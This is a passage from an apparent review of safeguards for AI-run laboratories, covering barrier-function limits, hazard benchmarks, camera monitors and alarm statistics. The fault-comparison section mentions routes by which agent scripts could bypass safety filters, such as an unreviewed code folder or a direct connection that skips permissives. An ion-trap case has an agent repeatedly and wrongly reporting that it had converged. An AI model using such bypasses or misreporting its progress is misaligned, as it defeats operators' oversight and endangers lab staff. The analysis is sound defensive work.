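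Simulation also has to resemble the equipment closely enough for its results to carry over. Li and colleagues report that researchers rarely measure this. In one robotics study that did, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 on the real robot. In a study of robotic endoscopy, recorded data suggested that a combination of controllers would work, but all 16 physical attempts ended in an emergency stop. Both studies measured whether the robot completed its task, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for laboratory hazards, such as the share of real overheating events that a simulator would have predicted.

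Even an imperfect simulator is useful because it can find some errors with little effort. In industrial robot programming, the manufacturer's simulator revealed unreachable targets and a suction gripper that released at the wrong height, which checks of the code alone had missed. A pass in simulation is much weaker evidence than a failure, though, since a script may pass only because the simulator leaves something out.

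### Limiting a command while the reactor runs

The checks described so far approve a script or request before it starts. But a reactor's temperature changes continuously, and a heating rate that is fine at 50 °C may be too fast at 78 °C. *Safe-SDL* proposes a control barrier function, a formula that limits each command according to how close the system is to its boundary. If a command exceeds that limit, the software changes it by the smallest amount that satisfies the formula rather than refusing it.

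The method comes from control theory. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, review the mathematics and its use in cars, drones and walking robots. It starts with a function h that is zero or positive when the system is safe, like the ones that define the safe set. In its simplest form, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive constant. The safety margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. At the boundary, where h is zero, it may not shrink at all. If the system starts inside the safe set and always obeys the rule, it never leaves.

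Take a reactor with a limit of 80 °C, so that h = 80 − T, and let γ be 0.1 per minute. As the temperature rises, h falls at the same rate, and the rule becomes

dT/dt ≤ 0.1 × (80 − T).

Suppose the reactor is at 70 °C and the agent requests a rise of 3 °C per minute. The rule allows at most 0.1 × (80 − 70), or 1 °C per minute, so the software sends the heater 1 °C per minute instead of 3. It would pass a request for 0.5 °C per minute unchanged.

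The allowed rate falls as the reactor warms, from 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C to 0.1 °C per minute at 79 °C. At the requested 3 °C per minute, the reactor would reach 80 °C in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Under the rule, it reaches about 76.3 °C after ten minutes and 79.5 °C after half an hour, and it approaches 80 °C without ever reaching it.

The constant γ determines how early the software intervenes. At 0.3 per minute, the software would allow the full 3 °C per minute up to 70 °C and slow the heating only above that. Intervening later saves time but leaves less margin for a heater that responds slowly or a reading that arrives late.

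### Adding heat that the model omits

The calculation assumes the reactor warms at exactly the commanded rate. Suppose the reaction adds 2 °C per minute, and the software's model leaves this out. This rate is realistic, since the vessel at Bayer was warming faster shortly before it exploded. Suppose also that the solvent boils well above 100 °C, so boiling doesn't hold the temperature down.

At 70 °C, the software still cuts the request to 1 °C per minute, but the reactor warms at 3 °C per minute. It passes 80 °C after about four minutes, when the software commands no heating but the temperature is still rising by 2 °C per minute. Above 80 °C, the rule gives a negative number, which is a command to cool.

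| Reactor temperature | Rate allowed by the rule (°C per minute) | Actual rate with the extra heat (°C per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 1 | 3 |
| 75 °C | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 80 °C | 0 | 2 |
| 90 °C | −1 | 1 |
| 100 °C | −2 | 0 |

If the software controls a cooling system that can remove this much heat, the temperature levels off near 100 °C, 20 °C over the limit. If it controls only the heater, it can do nothing more once the heater is off. The reactor then passes 100 °C about 14 minutes after the start and keeps warming until the reagents run out. In practice the reactor would probably warm faster, since most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

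Kolathaya and Ames (2018) analyse this kind of failure in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They show that under a limited disturbance, a suitable controller can keep the system inside a larger set than the original one. For the reactor, the boundary moves by the size of the disturbance divided by γ, or 2 / 0.1 = 20 °C. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this weaker guarantee to robots whose motors don't carry out commands exactly.

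A laboratory that knows the largest possible disturbance can allow for it in advance. For the reactor, it could subtract 2 °C per minute from the allowed rate, which has the same effect as setting the limit at 60 °C. The true temperature would then stay below 80 °C if the cooling was strong enough. But when the reaction gave off no heat, the software would still keep the reactor below 60 °C and rule out much of the range the researcher wanted to explore. For a new reaction, finding the largest possible disturbance may require calorimetry.

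A larger γ reduces the overshoot. At 0.5 per minute it would be 4 °C, but the software would brake later and rely more on fast cooling. The guarantee also depends on the thermometer's accuracy. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low, the software will let the true temperature approach 85 °C even if the model of the reaction is perfect.

Ames and colleagues' definition of a control barrier function requires that, in every state the function covers, the equipment can carry out at least one command that satisfies the rule. A reactor that runs a heat-releasing reaction and has a heater but no controllable cooling fails this condition at 80 °C. The formula 80 − T is therefore not a valid barrier function for that reactor, although software would still accept it and produce plausible commands. Someone who understands the reaction has to check this condition before anyone relies on the guarantee.

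### Which parts of Safe-SDL have been tested?

The theory behind control barrier functions is well established, and engineers have used them on real machines. *Safe-SDL* proposes combining them with simulation before execution and with defined operating limits for each laboratory. The barrier functions would run on dedicated hardware close to the equipment, so they could still limit a command if the planning software failed. *Safe-SDL* reports no experiment in which its complete design controlled a laboratory, and it leaves deployment results to later versions.

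Its section on validation relies on other evidence, including tests in which language models did badly on questions about laboratory safety. Those results support the case for external safeguards, but they don't show whether the proposed safeguards work.

*Safe-SDL* also describes a case in which its mechanisms supposedly prevented a runaway reaction. An AI planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. The simulator predicted a temperature spike of 300 °C and the software rejected the command, so the planner switched to adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. The example is chemically plausible and shows how the parts should work together. But it is very weak evidence that the system has prevented an accident, because it appears only as an illustrated timeline that doesn't identify the reaction or give measured temperatures.

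*Safe-SDL* links this case to an existing laboratory control system, which *UniLabOS* (2025) describes. That system ran real equipment in four demonstrations. It operated a liquid-handling robot, made 5.3 grams of an organic compound, coordinated the production and testing of battery electrolytes, and controlled a cell that splits water. None of these demonstrations used a control barrier function or involved preventing a runaway.

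*UniLabOS* and *Safe-SDL* use the abbreviation CRUTD for different procedures. In *UniLabOS*, it stands for create, read, update, transfer and delete, the operations that keep the digital inventory current as materials move. In *Safe-SDL*, it stands for create, read, undergo, test and do, the sequence that simulates and checks a command before execution. *UniLabOS* also describes simulations that check for collisions and track liquid volumes before a run, so part of *Safe-SDL*'s approach exists in working software. But its demonstrations focus on coordinating equipment and don't measure how many dangerous commands those simulations would stop.

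The experiment with the water-splitting cell came closest to testing automatic protection. When dissolved solids in the water reached 1,965 parts per million, the software changed the cell's operating mode to protect the catalyst, and the current fell from 1.5 to about 0.69 amperes. Because the software responded to a measured change in the water, this protection resembles a trip more than a barrier function.

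The barrier function would be fairly simple to test directly. A laboratory could fill a reactor with water, add a second heater that the software doesn't account for, and measure how far the temperature rises above the limit.

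## How well do AI models recognise laboratory hazards?

The safeguards described so far work only if someone has foreseen the danger. An engineer chooses the trip's limit, a chemist sorts substances into reactive groups, and an operator sets a range for each device. A model that could recognise hazards might notice a problem that nobody had written a rule for. Several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) give some idea of how often models recognise hazards, though most test something easier than the job of an unattended agent.

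Recognising a hazard involves at least four abilities. Here is how they would apply to the acid rinse and the shared waste bottle:

1. Knowing a rule. Someone asks the model whether acid and bleach can go in the same bottle, and it answers that they give off chlorine.
2. Spotting a hazard in a described scene. A page of notes mentions, among many other details, that yesterday's experiment left bleach in the waste bottle. Nobody asks about chlorine.
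3. Seeing a hazard in an image. The model gets a photograph of the bench, and the bottle's label faces half away from the camera.
4. Acting on a hazard during a long task. Hours into a campaign, with a yield to improve, the agent has to think of the bottle, stop, and send the rinse somewhere else.

A model can have any of these abilities and lack the next one. Only the fourth prevents an accident, but it is the hardest to test, so most of the evidence is about the others.

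### Rules and written scenes

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) is now mostly of historical interest, because the 19 models it covers date from 2024 and 2025. It tests knowledge of laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions, 632 text-only and 133 with an image. It also has 404 written scenarios, with 1,616 open-ended questions about hazards and 1,512 about the consequences of an action. Graders check how much of a reference answer each response covers.

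In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gases in a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet with a sliding window. The window is open 18 inches, and a stack of cardboard boxes is nearby. Asked for the most common hazard, a model named a chemical spill and an obstructed evacuation route. The reference answer also included obstructed evacuation, but its other hazard was toxic gas exposure, which the model missed.

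An answer like this may be worse than no answer because it sounds complete. A student who read it would probably move the boxes and carry on. However, many laboratories treat 18 inches as a normal working height for the window, so the hood may have been containing the gas. Answers to open questions about hazards are often disputable in this way, and even a very good chemist might not score 100%.

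The best model scored 67.85% on hazard identification. A safeguard with that score would miss about one hazard in three, whereas the weakest band for a safety instrumented function allows one failure in ten. The comparison is loose because the test scenarios aren't a random sample of what goes wrong in laboratories, but the gap is wide enough that a more careful comparison would probably give the same result.

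A model's ability to answer questions may also be a poor guide to its practical skill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* that tested agents on designing, running and analysing experiments. Models that did well on questions about the field did not reliably do well at the laboratory work.

### Hazards in images

A camera can show hazards that nobody thought to write down, but the model has to recognise them. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models on 164 tasks, using images from cameras on the head, torso and wrists of a robot at a workbench, fume hood or sink. Each task has one of four danger levels, which determines the right response: carry on, check and correct, stop and alert a person, or refuse.

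Each model took two kinds of test. The first had 1,439 multiple-choice questions about what the images showed, what could go wrong and what to do next. In the second, "semi-open" kind, the model wrote its own answer within a fixed structure, identifying the unsafe factors in the scene, the type of hazard they created and a safe sequence of actions. Its score depended on how well the answer matched human annotations.

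An item in this style for the reactor bench might show the robot holding a beaker of acid beside the waste bottle, with an instruction to empty the beaker. A multiple-choice question might ask which hazard symbol is on the bottle. In the semi-open version, the model would have to notice the symbol without a hint, connect it with the acid, and refuse.

Scores dropped by an average of 32.0% from the multiple-choice test to the semi-open one. The table shows some of the results as percentages. For tasks in the two most dangerous levels, the last column shows the share whose danger the model or person apparently underestimated.

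| | Multiple choice | Semi-open | Danger underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 48.6 | 34.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

The two tests measure somewhat different things, so a drop in score does not by itself prove that the models were guessing from the options. But people's scores fell by less than five points, so the semi-open test can't be unreasonably hard. The last column matters most for an unattended laboratory, because a model that rates a dangerous task as fairly safe will go ahead with it. These models rated between a fifth and a third of the dangerous tasks as fairly safe.

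Models seem to have more trouble seeing hazards than reasoning about them. GPT-5.2 got 91.5% of the multiple-choice reasoning questions right but only 69.3% of the multiple-choice perception questions. Sun and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's ability to judge risk depends largely on whether it perceives the unsafe factors. Clear glass and colourless liquids probably make hazards harder to see.

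GPT-5.2 found about 70% of the unsafe factors on the annotators' lists, but only about 42% of the factors it named were on those lists. Some of the others may have been real hazards that the annotators overlooked. The model's plans scored an average of 86.6 out of 100, but only half of them passed, presumably because one unsafe step can make an otherwise good plan fail.

GPT-5.2 generated many of the benchmark's candidate tasks from human experts' examples, a weakness that may have given it an advantage. It had the best semi-open score among the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, but its lead was only about one point, so any advantage was probably small.

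*BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having chemists and robotics experts write all 1,000 questions. Sixty of these are multiple-choice questions about safety and correct practice, each with a photograph. Three chemists who had not helped build the benchmark averaged 95.0% on these sixty questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 28.3%. Random guessing would get about 30% of the benchmark's image questions right, so GPT-5.5 did no better than chance.

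The older GPT-5.4 answered 35 questions correctly (58.3%), while its successor, GPT-5.5, answered only 17 correctly. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The question format can't explain it either, because GPT-5.5 did well on other multiple-choice questions in the same benchmark. Whatever the reason, a laboratory can't assume that a newer model is better at recognising hazards, and it would have to repeat its own tests after every upgrade.

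ACE-Brain-0-8B, a small open model for robots, scored highest at 76.7%, although it did worse than Claude Opus 4.7 on the benchmark as a whole. These rankings are uncertain because there were only 60 questions, which gives each score a margin of error of about ten points or more in either direction. Some of the questions are also about proper technique rather than danger. Lin and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer from superficial visual cues, so the remaining ones are probably harder to judge than an average scene.

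These seem to be the newest public scores on laboratory hazards, and they all describe older models. No scores appear to be public for the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, the GPT-6 models or Gemini 4. Those models may well be much better, but GPT-5.5's result is a reason to check before relying on that.

Another result from *BEAKER* suggests that much of the difficulty lies in vision. Lin and colleagues asked three models to put the steps of a procedure in order after watching a video of about 50 seconds. The models' scores roughly doubled when they also got an expert's written description of the video. This was not a safety task, but the result fits the pattern in *LABSHIELD*. A model that would recognise the acid and bleach in a written note may overlook them in a picture.

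Human experts don't always score far above AI models. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models with photographs, spectra and records from real experiments, using open questions about what was happening or what to do next. Each answer earned 0 to 3 points under a question-specific scoring guide. On 100 questions about organic synthesis, five PhD participants averaged 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%.

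Only 21 of the benchmark's 756 questions are in its safety category, so its results don't show that models match experts at recognising hazards. They do suggest that the human scores of around 90% in other benchmarks overstate how well people recognise hazards in practice. A graduate student checking an experiment by camera at 3 a.m. has no list of options to choose from and may do considerably worse.

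The most common errors in *LabOPBench* are also relevant to safety. The three best models often misread the evidence, and they often gave explanations or recommended actions that conflicted with it. A monitor that correctly reports a cloudy liquid does little good if the agent then continues with a step that needs a clear liquid.

### From seeing a hazard to handling it

An agent that recognises a hazard must also be able to act on it. In another part of *BEAKER*, models had to mark the exact part of a device that a robot should touch, such as a valve or a nozzle. They averaged 9.7 out of 100. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 34.5, and the chemists scored 88.0. An agent with a robot arm might therefore recognise a leak but fail to find the valve that would stop it.

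A robot can also cause an accident by doing the right task clumsily. *SafeLab*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests for this in simulation. It has 64 tasks in which a robot handles liquids, operates instruments or rearranges glassware. The simulator computes a success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the goal, and a safe success rate, which is the share that reach it without a safety violation. For instance, if a robot fills a beaker to the right level but spills acid on the bench, the attempt should count towards the first score but not the second.

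In all three areas, the safe success rate across five robot-control models was more than 30 percentage points below the success rate. Much of this gap seems fixable, because adding a trained component that made small corrections to the robot's movements raised the safe success rate by 33 to 43 points without retraining the original models.

*SafeLab* also includes 50 replays on physical equipment, and the simulated safety result matched the real one in 86% of them. But the tasks concern spills, force and breakage, so the result doesn't carry over to chemical hazards such as overheating. The benchmark also measures how robots move, not whether they recognise hazards. It mainly shows that a robot can splash acid and still score well on a test that counts only finished tasks.

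### Knowledge that the agent didn't use

On long tasks, a model may also fail to use knowledge it has. Wang and colleagues observed this in the agent they ran behind their ion-trap safety filter. The problem concerned calibration rather than hazards, as the agent was only trying to make a measurement more precise.

The agent's task was to cancel magnetic noise from the power line, which disturbs the ion's quantum state, by sending a current through a coil to produce an opposing field. The noise contains several frequencies, all multiples of 60 Hz. The agent tried to cancel them by adjusting the overall strength and timing of the opposing signal, which helped at first and then stopped helping. The coil and its amplifier shift the timing of each frequency by a different amount, so no single timing setting can cancel them all.

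The agent kept refining the same two settings and repeatedly reported that it had converged on the best result. The operator had to tell it to measure and correct each frequency separately. The final correction increased how long the quantum state lasted from 0.18 to roughly 1.5 milliseconds, about eight times as long.

Afterwards, Wang and colleagues gave the same model the problems as separate, well-posed questions. They asked how to model the decay of the signal, how to correct each frequency, how to measure the coil's response while conditions drifted, and how much improvement was possible. The model answered all four correctly, although the operator had needed to steer it on each during the campaign.

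Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call context saturation. A language model's output depends on the preceding text, and after many rounds of adjusting two settings, that text is mostly about adjusting them. A new approach would have to contradict it. They argue that a human expert keeps the goal separate from the current method and notices when the method is exhausted.

Another explanation is that the separate questions were easier. Asking how to correct each frequency assumes that the frequencies need separate corrections, which the agent had failed to work out. Wang and colleagues accept that a question asked in isolation can't test whether a model would think to reframe the problem. They also caution that their account rests on one campaign with particular versions of a model. Restarting the agent with a clean summary should help if the long context is to blame, but the agent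 will need someone or something else to raise the question if the difficulty lies in thinking of it.

Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about hazard benchmarks, because in a benchmark the model is always asked about the hazard. Suppose the agent on the reactor bench has spent 30 runs improving the yield, and the coolant has left the jacket a little warmer each time. If a researcher asked what this could mean, the model would probably suggest that the reaction was giving off more heat or that the coolant line was starting to clog. If nobody asked during the campaign, the agent might treat the warmer coolant as a nuisance and adjust its settings to compensate. No published experiment seems to show whether agents overlook hazards in this way.

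Wang and colleagues suggest partial remedies. Ordinary software can detect when a model fits the data badly and prompt the agent to criticise its own approach, which it does reliably once asked. The laboratory can also restart the agent at intervals. They plan to add a second agent that only watches for stalled work and never controls the hardware, which would keep the details of the experiment out of its context. A laboratory could similarly put a fixed set of safety questions to a fresh copy of the AI model before each risky step, though this would need testing on real hazards first.

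### Two learned safeguards

Some developers have begun to build AI models into laboratory safeguards. *Self-Building Labs* (2026) cites El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent described in a June 2026 preprint on ChemRxiv. A laboratory using any such safeguard needs to know its detection rate (the share of hazardous situations that set off an alarm) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe situations that do).

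Both figures can be calculated for Chemist Eye, the camera-based monitor that Munguia-Galeano and colleagues built at the University of Liverpool. It uses cameras around the laboratory to check for people without lab coats and people who may have collapsed. A conventional vision program called YOLO first locates each person. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, then judges what the person is wearing or doing.

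If someone isn't wearing a lab coat, the system stops the mobile robots and plays a spoken warning. After ten minutes without a coat, it messages the staff. If someone seems to have collapsed, it alerts the staff immediately and tries to move the robots out of the way.

The wording of the questions strongly affected accuracy. In a first test with one person per image, a small model called LLaVA-Phi3 was right 74.0% of the time when asked whether the person was wearing a lab coat. When the software instead asked three questions in a row, including an open one about what the person was wearing, and searched the answers for words such as "coat", the model was right 97.5% of the time. The model itself was unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from the software around it.

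A harder test used 900 images, some with several people or with objects blocking the view. The table gives the detection and false-alarm rates calculated from its results.

| Hazard | Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible collapse | LLaVA-7B | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Possible collapse | LLaVA-Phi3 | 97.1% | 17.0% |
| Possible collapse | YOLOv8-Pose | 63.3% | 2.3% |
| No lab coat | LLaVA-7B | 86.0% | 9.3% |
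| No lab coat | LLaVA-Phi3 | 76.7% | 11.0% |

YOLOv8-Pose is a conventional program that tracks the positions of joints. It classified a person as collapsed if the torso was closer to horizontal than vertical, or if the person's outline was wider than tall. It missed more than a third of the simulated collapses, mostly because parts of the body were hidden, but it rarely raised a false alarm. It took 0.009 seconds per image, compared with 12 to 18 seconds for the language models.

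The language models detected nearly every collapse, but they also raised an alarm for roughly one in five people who were fine. The false alarm rate could be higher in a working laboratory, because the volunteers simulated accidents by kneeling or crawling, and a healthy technician who kneels to reach a low cupboard looks much the same.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues also asked the models where to send the robots after an accident or a fire. Without a list of possible positions, the models got this right in only two to six trials out of ten. Some of their answers would have sent a robot close to the fire, or to a position that didn't exist. The models did much better when ordinary software first removed every position near a person or a hazard, and they chose from the rest. GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, succeeded in 38 of 40 trials this way.

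Most of the safety in that second arrangement comes from the list. Once a fixed rule has removed the dangerous positions, even a random choice would keep the robots away from the fire, although they might block each other. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are "not yet trustworthy for making autonomous safety-related decisions" and recommend using them to alert people. They intend the system to supplement fire alarms and emergency shut-offs.

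The system detects fire with an infrared camera that measures the temperature at chosen spots. It raises an alarm above a fixed limit, as a trip would, and uses no learned judgment. The tests used a limit of 55 °C so that a hotplate could set off the alarm safely. Ordinary runs on the reactor bench go up to 75 °C, so the laboratory would need a higher limit there to avoid alarms on most runs.

The team ran these tests by replaying recordings and placing simulated accidents on a map. About half of the images used to test each hazard showed that hazard, whereas nearly every image in a real laboratory would show nothing wrong. At the same error rates, a much larger share of the alarms in a real laboratory would therefore be false, which would make them less useful.

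### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a model checks every step an agent takes on the reactor bench. It raises an alarm for 90% of hazardous steps and 5% of safe ones, which is much better than most of the results above. Over several months, the agent takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are hazardous.

The model catches 9 of the 10 hazardous steps. It also raises an alarm for 5% of the 9,990 safe steps, or about 500. The staff therefore get about 509 alarms, of which 9, or fewer than 2%, are real.

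In general, if a fraction p of steps is hazardous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

When hazards are rare (p is small), most alarms are false. Catching more of the hazards hardly changes this. A model that caught all 10 hazardous steps would still give only 10 real alarms out of about 510. Reducing false alarms helps much more, as the table shows for a detection rate of 90%.

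| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 9 | 2% |
| 1% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 9 | 90% |

The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Chemist Eye's language models had false-alarm rates of 9 to 25%. The best model reviewer in the *ChemTriage* tests withheld approval from 62% of sound synthesis plans.

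If a person needs five minutes to look into each false alarm, 509 alarms take about 42 hours, or nearly five hours per real hazard. That might be worthwhile if it prevents a chlorine leak. But a person who has found nothing wrong 50 times in a row will probably look less carefully at the next alarm, which may be real.

The laboratory could instead let each alarm stop the experiment automatically. It would then no longer rely on a tired reviewer, but false alarms would still interrupt safe experiments. If a typical experiment has 50 steps and false alarms occur independently, about 8% of safe experiments would finish without a stop at a false-alarm rate of about 5% per step. At a rate of 0.1%, about 95% would.

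In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes a blue solution for a contaminated one will do so at every step that uses the solution, so the 500 false alarms might come from only 30 or 40 causes. A person can then settle a whole group of alarms at once. Asking the same model twice is a poor way to filter out false alarms, however, because it will often repeat its mistake. Missed hazards can cluster in the same way, so a model that overlooks one unlabelled bottle may overlook every unlabelled bottle.

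The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the agent takes hazardous steps. If a better agent takes 1 hazardous step in every 10,000 instead of 10, the laboratory is safer, but the same monitor gives about 500 false alarms for at most one real one. Staff would have even less reason to take an alarm seriously.

Checking fewer steps can reduce false alarms. Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 steps heat something or mix two liquids, and that all 10 hazardous steps are among them. If the model checks only those 200, it still catches 9 hazards but raises only about 10 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms are real. The model is no more accurate than before, however, and any hazardous step outside the 200 would go unchecked.

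## Which failures does each safeguard catch?

A trip's probability of failure on demand covers only demands that its sensor can detect, and a model's detection rate covers only the kinds of hazard it was tested on. To compare safeguards, a laboratory also needs to know which faults each one can respond to.

The table below compares five safeguards against ten faults on the reactor bench. Four of the faults are familiar: the 180 °C setpoint, the wrong label, the acid and bleach, and the blocked coolant line. The other six are:

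- Wrong units. The agent copies a temperature in °F from a procedure and sends the number as °C.
- Wrong order. The agent pumps all the reagents into a cold vessel and then heats it.
- Failed sensor. A thermometer or flow meter stops working, or keeps sending a normal-looking value that is wrong.
- Unknown reaction. Two substances react in a way that nobody has recorded.
- Misleading log. An old entry gives the heater's limit as 180 °C, which was correct for a different solvent, and the agent plans with it.
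- Unlisted equipment. Someone has added a second heater to the vessel without entering it in the safety configuration.

"Caught" means that the safeguard would stop the fault before it caused harm, if it is working and switched on. "Conditional" means that the result depends on details of the fault or the setup. An M marks entries based on measurements, in which researchers tested a similar safeguard against a similar fault. The rest are inferred from how each mechanism works. The simulation gate is a filter like the one on the ion trap, and learned judgment is a model that reviews each command with access to the logs and a camera.

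| Fault | Trip | Incompatibility checker | Permissive | Simulation gate | Learned judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint of 180 °C | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught (M) | Conditional (M) |
| Wrong label | Conditional | Missed | Conditional | Missed | Conditional |
| Acid into bleach | Missed | Conditional | Missed | Missed | Conditional (M) |
| Blocked coolant line | Conditional | Missed | Missed | Missed | Conditional |
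| Wrong units | Conditional | Missed | Conditional | Conditional (M) | Conditional (M) |
| Wrong order | Conditional | Missed | Conditional | Missed | Conditional |
| Failed sensor | Conditional | Missed | Conditional | Missed | Conditional |
| Unknown reaction | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Missed | Conditional |
| Misleading log | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Conditional |
| Unlisted equipment | Missed | Missed | Conditional | Conditional (M) | Conditional |

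Only six of the 50 entries are based on measurements. The three for the simulation gate come from tests in which Wang and colleagues tried to get unsafe scripts past their filter. The three for learned judgment come from tests by Zhang and colleagues on synthesis plans and by Sun and colleagues on laboratory scenes. Zhang's and Sun's teams both asked the models to look for problems, so their results probably overstate how well an unprompted model would do.

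### Numbers over a limit

All six "caught" entries are in two rows, the 180 °C setpoint and the misleading log. In both cases, a number exceeds a preset limit. The trip, the permissive and the simulation gate compare the number with the limit, regardless of why the agent chose that number. Wang and colleagues designed their filter for an agent that means no harm but may reason badly or pick up misleading text from logs and error messages. The filter's decision doesn't depend on the log, so a false entry there can't change it.

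A reviewing model would probably read the same log as the agent and may accept 180 °C for the same reason, which would be another common-cause failure. A different false entry, such as one listing the waste bottle as empty, could get past the engineered safeguards too, because no number would be out of range.

Whether these safeguards catch a unit error depends on whether the mistaken value falls outside the permitted range of 40 to 75 °C. If a procedure calls for 140 °F (60 °C) and the agent requests 140 °C, the permissive and the gate both block the request. But if the procedure calls for 68 °F (20 °C) and the agent requests 68 °C, the request is within range. The trip doesn't activate because the vessel never reaches 81 °C, and the reaction runs 48 °C too hot.

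Attaching a unit to every number helps a little. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes software that would check the units and range of each instrument call before sending it. The software would reject a temperature in millilitres, but it could not detect that the agent had written "°C" after a Fahrenheit number. A model that compares the command with the original procedure could catch that error. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models did well on questions about a single quantity.

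### Faults that no limit describes

The trip is the only engineered safeguard that can respond to a coolant line that blocks during a run. Its entry is conditional because shutting off the heater and feed pumps doesn't stop reagents already in the vessel from reacting.

Each command can be within its limits even when the steps are in the wrong order, so a safeguard needs a rule about the sequence to catch this error. *Safe-SDL* would include such rules in its mathematical description of safe operation, alongside limits on temperature and pressure. The sequence rules would cover the cold vessel only if someone had thought of that sequence in advance.

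Limits on separate devices can leave a similar gap. In the ion trap, several channels can feed one laser beam, and each can be within its own limit while their combined power is too high, so the operator has to configure a combined limit. On the reactor bench, two pumps could overfill the vessel in the same way. *LabGuard* (2026) describes software that checks each robot action against the current contents, volume, temperature and capacity of each container, and can block or modify the action. That could catch the overfilling, but the software's tests used simulated laboratory tasks, where it is much easier to keep an accurate record of what a bottle contains than on a shared bench.

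A permissive that fails closed can handle a sensor that stops sending readings. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* also proposes flagging missing and outdated readings, then restricting the agent to reading data or asking a person to confirm. Neither measure catches a meter stuck at a plausible value. *Safe-SDL* suggests comparing readings with a simulation's predictions. A persistent difference would show that either the sensor or the simulation was wrong, but not which. The trip's entry depends on which sensor fails, because the trip can work without the heater's thermometer but not without its own thermocouple.

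The second heater defeats the trip because the contactor cuts power only to the first. The thermocouple detects the extra heat, but the second heater stays on. The simulation gate should catch the second heater if the agent's script names it, because the ion-trap filter is designed to block any device without configured limits. Based on the tests, however, Wang and colleagues listed undeclared channels among the cases outside the filter's protection. They also found that a scan of the folder where the agent saves its code could bypass the filter by running a new file before any review.

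Du and colleagues worry about similar routes at the Advanced Photon Source. A script supplied to an agent could open its own connection to the control system and skip the permissives. They recommend making such scripts use the same controlled tools as the agent. They also want a common lock where commands from agents, notebooks and people's control screens all pass, as close to the hardware as possible. They don't regard these measures as a replacement for interlocks at the instrument.

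For an unknown reaction, the checker can block a compound that isn't in its database, but it misses an unrecorded reaction between two listed compounds. The permissive can block a recipe that no chemist has approved, but the chemist may not know about the reaction either. The trip is then the only safeguard left, and it works only if the reaction produces heat slowly enough.

### Where learned judgment differs

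Every entry for learned judgment is conditional, because the evidence has to reach the model and the model has to draw the right conclusion from it. When both happen, the model can respond to faults that the engineered safeguards miss, without anyone having to write a rule for each one. It might spot a second heater in a photograph, or flag a liquid whose colour doesn't match its label or coolant that leaves the jacket warmer on every run.

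No entry in the same column is "caught", even for the 180 °C setpoint, which a simple comparison would stop. On benchmarks, models overlook hazards that any safety manual lists. Their answers can also vary between runs, unlike the ion-trap filter's decisions, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

This matters most when an agent retries. Suppose a reviewing model catches a certain mistake 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. If the agent makes the mistake ten times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, whereas a working permissive would block all ten.

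Engineered safeguards generally miss hazards that nobody has specified or measured. An AI model's judgment can catch some of these, but it is unreliable even on familiar hazards. An engineer can predict many of the hazards an interlock will miss by checking what its sensor measures and what its switch controls. It's much harder to predict which hazards a model will overlook, and they may change with the model's next version.

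Three accidents, none involving an AI agent, provide a rough test of this pattern. The facts come from investigations, but the judgments about which safeguards could have helped are inferences.

### Therac-25, 1985–1987

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. According to Leveson's account in *Medical Devices*, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so that account relies on lawsuits, letters and US government records.

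The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment used about 100 times the beam current, and a turntable had to place a metal target and a filter in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL relied more on software for the Therac-25 and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware.

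*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a radiation overdose in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. An operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator edited fast enough, one part of the software used the new setting while another kept the old one. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second.

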